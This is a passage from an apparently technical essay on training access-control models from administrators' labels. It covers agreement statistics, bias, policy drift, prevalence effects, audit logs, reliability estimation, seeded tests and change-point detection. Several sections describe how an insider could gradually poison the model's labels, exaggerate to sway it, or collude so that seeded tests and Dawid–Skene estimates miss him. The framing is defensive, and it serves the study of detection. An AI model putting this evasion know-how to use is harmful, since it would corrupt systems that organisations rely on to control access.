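Suppose that two administrators each approve 92% of cases and agree on 90%. By chance, both would approve 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.64% of the cases and both would refuse 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64%, which makes *p<sub>e</sub>* 0.8528. Kappa is then

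$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.8528}{1 - 0.8528} = \frac{0.0472}{0.1472} \approx 0.32$$

The reason is easier to see in a count of 100 cases.

| | Second administrator approves | Second administrator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First administrator approves | 87 | 5 |
| First administrator refuses | 5 | 3 |

The two administrators each refuse eight requests, but only three of these are the same. They therefore mostly disagree on refusals, which are the most important decisions for the model to learn from. For the administrator who approves everything, *p<sub>o</sub>* and *p<sub>e</sub>* are both 0.90, so kappa is 0.

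Kappa measures whether administrators agree, not whether they are right, so it can't separate noise from bias. If all 20 administrators approve every contractor's export and judge the other cases alike, kappa will be 1 even though the labels on the contractors' exports will all be wrong. Kappa also depends on how rare refusals are, so two equally careful pairs of administrators can get different scores if one pair sees fewer improper requests. With only eight refusals each, a few cases can change the score a lot. It is best to report kappa with the table it came from.

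The measurement also takes extra work, since normally only one administrator sees each case. Having a second administrator review 100 cases a month would add 5% to the invented company's review work. Estimating how reliable each administrator is takes even more data.

Security analysts who triage alerts face a similar problem. False alarms can greatly outnumber real attacks, and two analysts who dismiss nearly every alert will agree nearly all the time. The experiments on access reviews can't show how often security analysts disagree. Analysts have an advantage over access reviewers because a later investigation sometimes reveals whether an alert was real.

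### Disagreement about phone permissions

For *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, researchers at ETH Zurich and Huawei asked 307 smartphone users in the United States and Britain to write a short statement of their privacy preferences. The participants then decided whether familiar apps should have access to things such as their camera, contacts or location, making 14,682 decisions on 111 different requests.

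The best language model, without anyone's privacy statement, gave the same answer as the majority of users on 86% of the requests. But some users' answers differed greatly from the majority's, and one model agreed with one user only 27% of the time. Agreement among users was often weak. Excluding the 12 requests for which the researchers had defined a right answer, more than three-quarters of users gave the same answer on only 42 of 99 requests.

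The researchers considered six of those 12 requests clearly unnecessary, for instance because they had nothing to do with what the user was doing at the time. Users should have refused all of them but refused only 55% of the time. On two of the six, the majority did not refuse. A model that learned from the majority would not have learned to refuse those two either, and recruiting more users of the same kind would probably not have changed the result. The apps were well known, so people may have trusted them.

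The participants were not entirely consistent with themselves either. Some also reported which permissions they had granted on their own phones. The study had asked the same question about 472 of these, and participants' answers matched what they reported 77% of the time. Some may have changed their minds since granting the permission, and others may have decided differently because nothing was at stake in the study.

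Adding eight of a user's own past decisions to the phone model's instructions lowered its agreement with the user by about one percentage point. The model became more cautious, allowing fewer things that users would have refused but refusing more that they would have allowed. By contrast, Wu and colleagues found that a few examples helped their permission assistant considerably. The difference may be partly because the phone model already had the user's privacy statement, so the examples had less to add.

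The researchers also showed participants some of the personalised model's decisions and its reasons for them. In the 611 cases where the model and the participant had given opposite answers, participants sided with the model 49% of the time, rejected its answer 42% of the time, and were unsure in the rest. This may mean that nearly half of the model's apparent errors were errors in the labels.

But the users had just read an argument for the model's answer and no equally fluent argument for their own. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model was right or merely persuasive. Users who had first refused access switched to allowing it only 27% of the time, while those who had first allowed it switched to refusing 60% of the time. They weren't simply accepting whatever the model told them, although arguments for caution may be easier to make convincing. A company that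 let administrators revise their labels after reading the model's reasons would face the same uncertainty, as well as the problem of echoed recommendations.

Phone users decide about their own data, as did the people who taught Wu and colleagues' assistant. Administrators apply a shared policy to other people's requests and may have to answer for the result, so they might agree with one another more than phone users do. But they also know less about what each person needs.

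### Unequal treatment

Bias for or against particular people is harder to establish than a general lean towards approval. In *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies*, Bartsch and Sasse (2012) observe that access decisions lean towards business or security interests depending on the decision-maker's perspective and circumstances. That gives a company reason to expect uneven treatment, but it isn't evidence that administrators favour one department over another, senior staff over junior staff, or permanent employees over contractors.

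In the experiment by Baumer and colleagues, reviewers handled permissions for teams in graphic design, social media and event management, but the published analysis compares the preselected answers, not the teams. The researchers released all 16,320 decisions, so someone could check whether participants treated the teams differently. Even that wouldn't settle whether real administrators are biased, because the participants were students with no reason to please fictitious employees. Outsiders can seldom check real companies because, as Nobi and colleagues point out, few public datasets come from real organisations.

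Raw approval rates are a poor test of administrator bias. If a company approves 95% of requests from permanent staff and 70% of those from contractors, its access policy may require that gap. A better test is to compare, for each group, the share of requests allowed by the policy that administrators refused and the share of requests forbidden by it that they approved.

According to Groll, the reviewer is usually the employee's own supervisor, so sales staff get their labels from a sales manager and accountants from a finance manager. If the sales manager is generous and the finance manager is strict, a model that takes department as an input will learn to treat the two departments differently, even though each manager applied the same standard to everyone they reviewed. Random assignment would spread each manager's habits over all departments, but it would also send many cases to someone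 who doesn't know the applicant.

Seniority could matter simply because refusing one's boss is awkward. If administrators approve a director's improper requests for this reason, the model may learn to approve anything a director requests. It would then do the same for directors whom no administrator has met.

### Administrators who exaggerate

An honest but determined administrator may try to pull the model towards his own view. Suppose he shares a specialised system with one colleague, and each labels half of its requests. He thinks 60% of a certain kind of request should be approved, while she thinks 30% should. If both label sincerely, approvals make up 45% of the labels, so the model refuses these requests. If he approves everything instead, approvals rise to 65% and the model approves them. He has then labelled 40% of his cases against his own judgement, but he prefers the resulting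 rule. In the log this looks like rubber-stamping or poisoning, although he may believe he is correcting his colleague's excessive caution.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this behaviour mathematically for preference training. A learning method is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. The paper proves that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof.

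One of their examples, with two people and two possible outcomes, applies easily to access control. Suppose the first administrator cares only about speed and the second only about security. Rule A provides 0.5 of each, while Rule B provides 0.75 of speed and no security. If the company adds up the benefits, it chooses Rule A, which scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, over Rule B, which scores 0.75.

The first administrator now pretends that he actively dislikes security. His reported benefit from Rule A drops to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while his benefit from Rule B stays at 0.75. The totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the company chooses B. His true benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and his colleague's falls from 0.5 to 0.

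The damage can be worse with more people. The researchers show that under one existing method, a single person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a strong preference about something nobody really cares about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* people, a strategyproof method (one where nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences) achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit in the worst case. For 20 administrators, that is 5%. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. It implies that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter, ignoring everyone else, or always choose between the same two options, even when both are bad.

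This worst case is less worrying for access control because it assumes that people may want entirely different things, whereas administrators are supposed to apply the same policy. A single decision to approve or refuse also has only two options, so restricting the choice to two loses nothing. If each administrator had one vote on each group of requests and the majority decided, nobody could gain by voting against his own view. The determined administrator succeeded because the model counted every label he gave instead of giving him one vote. However, what a neural network learns from one group of requests affects its decisions on others, so he might still mislabel one kind of request to influence a different one.

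The proposed remedy is to use the median of the administrators' ratings. Suppose three administrators rate the risk of a request at 4, 6 and 8. The average is 6. If the first exaggerates and says 0, the average falls to about 4.7, which is closer to his real rating of 4. The median is 6 whether he says 4 or 0, so he gains nothing by exaggerating.

Their method estimates each person's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of the outcome, with an allowance for uncertainty in the estimates. It is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates leave some room for manipulation, but the room shrinks as each person supplies more labels. The guaranteed limit on the loss of average benefit has two parts, which grow in proportion to

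$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} \quad \text{and} \quad k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of labels from each person. More people reduce the first part but increase the second. To stop the second from growing when the number of administrators doubles, each of them would have to supply four times as many labels.

The guarantees also require that the available outcomes include every combination of the features within some range. In the example, the company would have to be able to combine any level of speed with any level of security. Access control often involves a trade-off between the two, so the condition may fail where administrators have the most reason to exaggerate. The theorems are also about simplified learners, so they don't show how often real people exaggerate or how well the median would work in a company.

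The median protects only against a minority. If 11 of the 20 administrators share a bias, the median will share it too.

### When the odd one out is right

Sometimes a single administrator knows something that her colleagues don't, and methods that discount unusual labels can then discount a correct one. She may know, for example, that an employee is standing in for a colleague on leave or needs temporary access for training, two cases that Baumer and colleagues mention. In *Real life challenges in access-control management*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009) interviewed 13 administrators and found that several people make and implement a policy, and that those who make it don't implement it. Knowledge about why a permission exists is therefore likely to be spread across several people.

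Suppose one contractor is moving the customer database to a new system, and the policy allows exports for this purpose with the security office's written consent. An administrator who has seen the consent approves his request. Her colleagues have refused every other contractor, so her approval looks like an error. If the model discards it, the contractor will have trouble the next time he needs access. If the model learns from it without knowing about the consent, it may become more willing to approve contractors who have none.

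Both outcomes are wrong because the request form has no field for the consent. Adding the field, unlike collecting more labels on the old form, would show that administrators who seemed to disagree were answering two different kinds of request, each with a consistent answer.

Consistency doesn't show whether an administrator is using knowledge or bias, since one who always favours the sales department is consistent too. A better test is whether she can give a reason that a colleague could check against the policy. Asking for reasons takes time, and people may not cooperate. A specialist at an insurer, interviewed by Baumer and colleagues, recalled a review in which every decision needed a written note and one reviewer entered question marks each time. It may work better to ask only when an administrator departs from what her colleagues usually decide, although this puts pressure on her to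 conform.

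## When the meaning of a policy changes

An administrator who departs from her colleagues' usual decisions may be biased, better informed, or the first to apply a changed rule. An access system that learns from administrators keeps their old decisions as training labels. After a policy changes, some of those labels are wrong, even though they were right when administrators recorded them.

### Three honest reasons for the same labels

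Suppose that from January to June the invented company's administrators refuse every contractor's request to export the customer database, and from July onwards they approve every one. Nobody has been careless or dishonest, and there are at least three possible reasons for the change.

The company may have amended the written policy. For example, from 1 July the policy might allow anyone assigned to a sales project to export the database, and that would include all the contractors. The earlier refusals were correct when they were made, but the system would now learn the wrong answer from them. If the new rule were stricter, such as a ban on copying customer lists to laptops, the old approvals would be the outdated labels.

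What an attribute refers to may have changed. For example, until June, "contractor" on the request form meant a temporary salesperson. In July the company hired an outside firm to maintain the database, and the form now lists the firm's engineers as contractors too. The policy has always allowed exports for maintenance. The old refusals of contractors' export requests are still right for temporary salespeople, but they are wrong as examples for the engineers, and the model receives the same word for both.

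The administrators may instead have started reading the same words differently. The policy allows exports "needed for a current project". In spring they took that to mean a project with a signed contract, but by July they also accepted projects whose contracts were still being negotiated. Until the policy's owner decides which reading is correct, nobody can tell whether the old labels or the new ones are wrong.

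These causes need different repairs. After the amendment, the company should discard or relabel the old refusals. After the outsourcing, it should keep them and add a field that distinguishes engineers from salespeople. If the interpretation of the policy sentence has shifted, the company should first rewrite the sentence, then relabel any decisions that no longer fit it.

### Passing a change to a trained model

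In a system with handwritten access rules, an administrator can edit one line and the change applies to the next request. A trained model has no such line to edit. Nobi and colleagues list administering learned access systems as one of the field's open challenges.

The company could correct its log and train a new model from scratch. This requires finding every outdated label, and the new model may also answer differently on requests unrelated to the amendment. Fine-tuning the existing model on new examples is quicker, but it can teach the change too weakly or erase what the model learned earlier.

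Suppose sales staff make 40 requests a month to copy customer lists to laptops, and the company bans this in June. Without an update, the model gets all 40 wrong. After fine-tuning, it gets 36 right, but it also gets about 50 (0.5%) of the other 9,960 requests wrong, all of which it had decided correctly before. It now makes about 54 errors instead of 40. A test on laptop requests alone would show a 90% success rate, so the company also needs a test set of requests whose answers should stay the same. Mixing such requests into the fine-tuning examples should reduce forgetting, as long as the mix excludes the outdated approvals.

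Martínez Llamas, Preuveneers and Joosen (2023), in *Effective Machine Learning-based Access Control Administration through Unlearning*, propose another approach, *machine unlearning*, a family of methods that try to remove the influence of chosen training examples without repeating the whole training. It seems well suited to an amendment because the company can identify the labels it wants to remove. But removing the old approvals doesn't teach the model the new policy. Without labels for requests involving laptops, the model would have to rely on similar requests, such as copying a list to a shared drive, and administrators may have approved most of those.

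A company that relies on ordinary feedback to teach the model a policy change could wait years. Suppose the model has 200 approvals of laptop requests from January to May, treats the share of approvals as its confidence, and decides alone above 90%. In June, after the policy has changed, it goes on approving these requests without review. A random re-review of 1% of its decisions catches an average of 0.4 of these approvals a month. It takes 23 refusals to bring the share of approvals below 90%, which would take nearly five years at that rate. Somebody therefore has to label examples of the new rule deliberately after an amendment.

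### A policy swap after 5,600 requests

To test how their smart-home learners adapt to change, Karimi and colleagues replaced one household policy with another after 5,600 requests. Every learner's error rate rose slightly and then fell. Online Cover, a bandit algorithm that maintains a small set of candidate policies, adjusted fastest. It and one other bandit method adapted better than the ordinary supervised learner.

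The rise looks slight partly because the researchers averaged the errors over all decisions since the first. Suppose a learner has been wrong 11% of the time over 5,600 requests and then gets half of the next 280 wrong. Its running average is

$$\frac{0.11 \times 5600 + 0.5 \times 280}{5880} \approx 12.9\%$$

The average error rate over the last 280 decisions alone would be 50%. At that rate, the running average would reach 15%, the limit Karimi and colleagues give as an example, only after 640 decisions. A company should therefore measure recent errors separately.

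The test was also easier than a real change would be. From the first request after the swap, all the feedback followed the new policy without error. In a company, some administrators won't have read the announcement and will keep labelling by the old rule. If silence counts as agreement, their failure to respond will also count as support for the old rule.

The two household policies also have no locations in common. The first refers to places such as the yard and the basement, and the second to the kitchen, the living room and two bedrooms. No record from before the swap could therefore contradict one from after it, so the task was closer to learning a second household's rules than to unlearning the first's. The policies do share three family roles and six operations, such as ordering online, and what the learner had learned about those could still mislead it for a while.

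A partial change is harder to detect because most decisions stay correct. If the company changed only the rule on contractors' exports, ten of its 10,000 monthly decisions would become wrong, and the recent error rate, even if measured perfectly, would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. The learners in the experiment recovered from a complete change with perfect feedback, which is only weak evidence that they would detect an unannounced change to one rule.

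### When improper requests become rare

Administrators may also shift their standards because the access system is working well. As the model learns to refuse obviously improper requests by itself, fewer of the requests that reach human reviewers are improper, and experiments suggest that people judge differently when such cases are rare.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked students whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue ones rarer for some participants. Those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier rejected, while the other participants' judgments did not change. This happened even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, or told them to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more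 common instead, participants' concept of blue narrowed.

Their last study comes closest to access review. Participants played members of an ethics board and decided which of 240 proposed studies to allow. Once unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found a similar widening in what people count as mental illness, although the effects were small.

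A larger body of research finds that people are more likely to miss things when they are rare. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, although their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed. In some experiments, rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to 30% or 40%. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished and that the average effect is too high.

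Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, found the same problem in email security. Their participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed. They describe a "prevalence paradox" in which the more attacks the software removes, the more likely the person is to fail on those that remain.

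Feedback may explain why rarity has opposite effects. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues repeated the task with coloured dots and reduced the share of blue ones from 50% to 10%. Participants who were told after each answer whether it was right became more reluctant to answer "blue", while those who weren't told became more willing to. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how seldom they are answering "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious.

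Other tasks fit this explanation only partly. In the visual-search studies, people became more reluctant even without feedback, though less than with it. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, both experts and novices looking for cancerous blood cells became more reluctant with feedback, but neither group shifted significantly without it. Expertise may also matter. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more willing to diagnose a fracture when fractures were common, and novices when they were rare, although the statistical evidence for that difference was weak.

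Either effect would make the labels less accurate. Suppose the invented company's model improves until only 40 of the 2,000 escalated requests are improper, down from 200. If the share that administrators miss rises from 10% to 35%, they wrongly approve 14 of the 40. That is fewer than the 20 they missed before, but more than a third of the labels on improper requests are now wrong. If administrators instead broaden their idea of an improper request and refuse 3% of the 1,960 proper ones, they add 59 wrongful refusals to at most 40 correct ones, so most of the refusals in the training data would be mistakes.

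None of these experiments tested access reviewers, so we don't yet know which effect would dominate. Wrongful approvals seem the more likely problem, because administrators hear fewer complaints about them than about wrongful refusals. If Lyu and colleagues are right, people who hear mostly about their false alarms become more reluctant to raise any alarm. This reluctance may be reversible. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short block of frequent targets, with immediate feedback, made people more willing to report targets once they were rare again.

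### Standards that change during the work

People can also revise a standard by applying it. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues gave nine software practitioners up to 40 minutes to build automatic checks for a language model's output. The model picked out well-known names from 100 tweets, and the participants graded its answers as good or bad to show what the checks should catch.

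Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad answer, and those five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them first rejected any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. One participant told the researchers, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The researchers call these changes *criteria drift*.

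Another participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. An administrator who did this would keep producing consistent labels even as her judgement changed, so consistent labels do not prove that she still agrees with them. However, the participants were nine volunteers who set their own criteria in a single session. Administrators work from a written policy, so their judgement should drift less, except where words such as "needed" leave the decision to them.

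Such a change is not always an improvement. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether people are revising their criteria or only reacting to the particular examples they see. It treats the change as more worrying in experts, who based their initial criteria on their knowledge, than in lay users. In access review, an administrator who sees three suspicious exports in one week might become stricter about all exports, while a colleague with a different queue would not.

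*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool designed around the idea that people discover their criteria by working through examples. The criteria then have to combine into rules that cover every case, which gets harder as the cases become more varied. A company could do something similar by writing a clarification whenever administrators meet a request that the policy doesn't settle, so that gradual changes in how they interpret the policy would be recorded as dated amendments.

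### Telling honest drift from slow poisoning

An insider who poisons the model gradually can produce exactly the same labels as honest drift. Suppose approvals of contractors' export requests rise from none in ten in January to six in ten in September. The administrators may be reading the policy more generously, or one of them may be steering requests into his own queue. If *L* stands for the sequence of labels, Bayes' rule gives the odds between these explanations:

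$$\frac{P(\text{poisoning} \mid L)}{P(\text{drift} \mid L)} = \frac{P(L \mid \text{poisoning})}{P(L \mid \text{drift})} \times \frac{P(\text{poisoning})}{P(\text{drift})}$$

If the sequence is equally likely under both explanations, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the labels don't change the odds. The company can use a statistical test to find the month in which the labels changed, but it needs other evidence to learn why.

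One source of evidence is the policy's history, which the company can check for a dated amendment. Another is independent verdicts from several administrators, who review the same recent requests without seeing one another's answers or the model's recommendation. The third is *blind re-labelling* of old cases. The company takes requests from January, hides the decision, the date and the reviewer's name, attaches the facts as they stood at the time, and asks for a verdict under today's policy.

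| Cause of the new approvals | Dated amendment? | Independent verdicts on September's requests | Blind verdicts on January's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company amended the policy | Yes | Approve | Approve |
| "Contractor" covers different people | No | Approve | Refuse |
| Administrators read the policy differently | No | Approve | Approve |
| One administrator is poisoning the model | No | Refuse | Refuse |

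Real results will be less clear. If an insider persuades or recruits some of his colleagues, their labels will look like a general change in how reviewers read the policy. If he waits for a real amendment, he can make his own change look like a response to it. An honest specialist who knows something her colleagues don't will look like the poisoner in the last row. That pattern is therefore a reason to ask her for an explanation, but it doesn't prove guilt.

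Hiding the old decision matters because people may otherwise repeat it to stay consistent, as the participant in the grading study did. A batch of only old refusals could also skew judgements, because it would contain far more improper requests than usual, and Levari and colleagues found that people narrow a category when its members become common. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that the frequency of disease in one batch also affects judgements in the next. It is therefore safer to scatter the old cases through the ordinary queue.

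*Who Drifted* (2026) addresses a similar problem in automated evaluation, where one language model scores another's answers. If the scores fall, either the answers have become worse or the judge has become stricter. To create known cases of a changed judge, the researchers re-judged answers with a smaller model, or with the same model under harsher instructions that told it to choose the lower score when unsure between two. A manager who tells administrators to refuse when in doubt would have much the same effect. Re-judging the same cases isolates the effect of changing the judge, because the cases have not changed.

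Administrators will also reverse some old decisions by mistake. If they do so 10% of the time, a company that re-labels ten old refusals will see four or more reversals by chance only about once in every 80 such checks. Re-labeling fifty old cases would reveal smaller shifts and add 2.5% to a month's reviews.

### Version stamps and expiry dates

A company can store with each label the version of the policy that the administrator had on screen. When the company changes the policy, it can list the kinds of request affected and remove or redo only the older labels for those requests. Without such a list, it would have to keep every old label or discard them all, even if the change only corrected a spelling mistake.

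A version number can't prove that the administrator has read the new policy, and she may keep deciding from memory for a few weeks. The company should also keep dated versions of attribute definitions, so that it can tell, for example, when engineers began to count as "contractors". These records won't show changes in how people interpret wording that has stayed the same.

Expiry dates on labels help when nobody recorded a policy change. If labels expire after six months, the last of the 200 approvals for copying customer lists to laptops will be gone by the end of November. The model will then have only about two refusals from the random re-review. If its uncertainty rises when labels are scarce, it will start escalating these requests again after six months instead of nearly five years.

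Discarding labels after a fixed time can leave the training data with no examples of rare cases. Suppose administrators handle requests for emergency access to the payroll system twice a year on average, at irregular intervals. With a six-month limit, the training data will contain no examples of these requests about 37% of the time. A two-year limit reduces that to about 2%, but keeps outdated labels four times as long.

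A short memory also helps an attacker, because it leaves him fewer honest labels to outnumber.

A company can reduce the trade-off by letting common labels expire and sending rare ones back for blind re-labelling. Re-judging all 2,000 labels that expire each month would double the administrators' work, but re-judging only those from groups with fewer than five current labels might mean 50 cases. To do this, the company has to keep each full request, with its attribute values at the time, as well as the decision.

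## Finding bad labels and unreliable administrators

Version stamps and expiry dates remove outdated labels, but they don't catch a false approval recorded last week. To find it, a company has to compare administrators with one another, with known answers or with their own past behaviour. All of these comparisons need records that many systems don't keep.

### What the record must contain

A model can learn from an entry that holds only the request and the word "approve", but an investigator needs a fuller record. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes one for AI agents that need human approval before an irreversible action, such as merging code into a product. The paper notes that a log entry saying "Alice approved" doesn't identify what she approved or which version of the policy applied. Its record includes the reviewer's identity and credentials, a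 copy of the evidence shown on screen, the policy version and the time. An optional log pairs the system's proposals with the reviewers' approvals and edits.

An access system would need similar fields, plus one for how the case reached the administrator.

| What the company records | What it can then check |
|---|---|
| Who decided | Each administrator's error rate |
| What evidence was on the screen | Whether a careful person could have given the right answer |
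| What the model recommended, and whether the administrator saw it first | Whether the label is independent of the model |
| Which policy version applied | Whether the label was right at the time |
| Whether software assigned the case or someone picked it | Whether anyone is steering requests into a queue |

Such records can reveal the source of bad decisions. Bindschaedler and colleagues rebuilt them for 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, then simulated rules that would have skipped some of the human reviews. For translations, one rule for short, apparently low-risk passages skipped a further 8.21% of reviews, and human reviewers had reached a different outcome in about 63% of those cases. A company that tracked only the overall rate of disagreement would have seen it double, from 5.3% to 10.6%, without knowing why. However, the researchers acknowledge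 that a complete record can't show that the reviewer was right, and none of their datasets contained proof of reviewers' credentials.

Edits to the log also have to be detectable, since an insider who can change a label can change the entry about it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends a *hash chain* for the logs of AI agents. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data, and each entry in the chain includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes a refusal from March into an approval, that entry's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Shah and Kathrotia exclude the case of an operator who can rewrite the whole log, because he could recompute every later fingerprint too. Keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint with an outside auditor would make such a rewrite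 detectable.

Existing logs often fall well short of this. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed agents' logs and found that they rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

If several administrators review the same cases, a company can estimate how reliable each one is even when nobody knows the right answers. The usual method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Dawid and Skene. Applied to access requests, it works like this:

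1. Guess the right answer to each case, usually by taking the majority verdict.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count how often each administrator approved an improper request or refused a proper one.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each request is improper, so that reliable administrators count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities instead of yes-or-no guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

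*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which recommends the method when annotators make different kinds of mistakes, writes out the formulas for both alternating steps. With only two possible answers, step 3 gives request *i* the probability

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\pi \prod_j P(y_{ij} \mid \text{improper})}{\pi \prod_j P(y_{ij} \mid \text{improper}) + (1-\pi) \prod_j P(y_{ij} \mid \text{proper})}$$

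Here *π* is the share of all requests that are improper, and *y<sub>ij</sub>* is administrator *j*'s verdict on request *i*. Step 2 then estimates the share of improper requests that the administrator approves:

$$m_j = \frac{\sum_{i:\, j \text{ approved}} \gamma_i}{\sum_{i:\, j \text{ reviewed}} \gamma_i}$$

Suppose 10% of requests are improper and the method has estimated error rates for three administrators. Ana misses 10% of improper requests, Ben misses 40% and Carl misses 95%. Each wrongly refuses 2% of proper requests. Ana refuses a new request, while Ben and Carl approve it.

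| | If the request is improper | If the request is proper |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before anyone answers | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Ana refuses | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Ben approves | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Carl approves | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Product | 0.0342 | 0.0173 |

The probability that the request is improper is 0.0342 / (0.0342 + 0.0173), or about 66%, even though the majority approved it. Ana refuses improper requests 45 times as often as proper ones, so her refusal is strong evidence that this one is improper. Carl approves nearly everything, so his approval is almost no evidence that it is proper, and leaving him out would raise the probability only to 67%. If Ben and Carl were both as careful as Ana, the same three verdicts would give a probability of about 5%.

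The basic method assumes that an administrator's error rates are the same on every case, which is unfair to someone who handles the hard ones. An extension called GLAD, also described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, sets the probability of a correct label at 1/(1 + e<sup>−αβ</sup>), where *α* is the person's ability and *β* is how easy the case is. Someone with *α* = 1 would be right 88% of the time when *β* = 2, but only 55% of the time when *β* = 0.2.

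### Tests on simulated and real annotators

The method does well in simulation. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates five expert annotators, five mediocre ones and two adversaries who do worse than chance. With five labels per item, majority voting is right 87.3% of the time and the Dawid–Skene estimate is right 94.4% of the time. Replacing the adversaries with mediocre annotators narrows the advantage to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. The advantage widens to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators' errors depend on the right answer. This is encouraging for access control, where administrators lean towards approval. But the simulated adversaries lie about everything, and an insider who is honest about 95 cases out of 100 would have a low estimated error rate.

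In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the method to preference data for language models. In one of their datasets, 227 annotators made 10,461 comparisons, each between two answers. The researchers used the estimates to choose the better answer in each pair, dropped pairs that the method classified as ties, and gave more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. The method classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, so much of the effect may come from discarding doubtful pairs.

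The gains were modest for ordinary preference training. A small Llama model trained with DPO won 46.6% of its comparisons with an older GPT-4 model on a set of hard questions, up from 43.7%, but a Qwen model fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Some annotators got very low reliability scores, mostly because they had labelled too few examples for a stable estimate, so a company that acted on such scores could punish new employees who had done nothing wrong. A second dataset didn't identify its annotators, so the researchers used each label's position in the list instead, which may have added errors.

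### When administrators err together

The method assumes that administrators make their mistakes independently. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the method to two language models and expresses this assumption as a formula in which, given the true answer, the probability of a pair of labels is the product of their separate probabilities.

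Collusion breaks this assumption. Suppose Ben and Carl each miss only 10% of improper requests overall, but they have agreed to approve every contractor's request to export the customer database. Ana refuses one of these requests, and Ben and Carl approve it. The method treats their approvals as two independent pieces of evidence and gives a probability of only 5% that the request is improper. It also counts Ana's refusal as a probable mistake. If the company ran the method on contractors' exports alone, starting from the majority verdict, the method would rate Ben and Carl as always right and Ana as nearly always wrong.

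The method cannot detect a bias that all administrators share, even if they have not colluded, because it relies on disagreement between them to find errors. Cohen's kappa has the same limitation.

Known answers can help solve this problem. The GitHub study started its estimates from 400 labels that people had carefully checked. *VGGSounder* (2025), which describes a test set for AI models that process sound and video, keeps the answers to a trusted subset of cases fixed throughout the calculation. If Ben and Carl approve a contractor's request that the company knows is improper, this method has to count both approvals as errors.

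### Seeded test cases

A company can create such known answers by placing unannounced test cases in the administrators' queues. The policy's owner decides the right answer for each case beforehand. The software must not carry out an administrator's verdict on a test case or train the model on it.

Suppose an administrator approves 30% of improper requests without reading them. He has about a 4% chance (0.7⁹) of refusing nine improper test cases in a row, so the company has about a 96% chance of catching him at least once. But a single failure is weak evidence, because careful people also make mistakes.

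| Share of improper requests the administrator misses | Fails at least one of nine tests | Fails at least two of nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 7% |
| 10% | 61% | 23% |
| 30% | 96% | 80% |

If the company investigated everyone with two failures, it would usually find the rubber-stamper. If the other 19 administrators each missed 5%, it would also investigate one or two of them by mistake.

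Adding nine improper test cases to an administrator's queue of 100 in one month would nearly double the number of improper requests, from ten to 19. That might make him more alert than usual or let him guess that he is being tested. Adding three a month over a quarter would be less conspicuous. The test should also include some proper requests, because an administrator who refused everything would pass a test made up only of improper ones.

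An insider who lies only about contractors' exports can easily pass the test. Such requests make up only 5% of the improper requests in the company's queue, so nine test cases chosen at random would include none of them 63% of the time. The company therefore has to deliberately add test cases to its most sensitive groups. Even this may not catch an insider with an accomplice, because he can approve the requests his accomplice has told him about and refuse every other contractor, including the fictitious ones.

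### Watching for a change in one administrator

A company can also compare an administrator's recent behavior with his past behavior. A *change-point test* is used to detect when the pattern in a series of numbers changed. One of the simplest is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which adds up small departures from normal until the total is too large to attribute to chance.

Suppose an administrator reviews 100 requests a month and normally approves 90, with a standard deviation of three. The company wants to notice a rise of about three approvals, so it sets the reference value halfway, at 91.5. If *x<sub>t</sub>* is the number of approvals in month *t*, the score is

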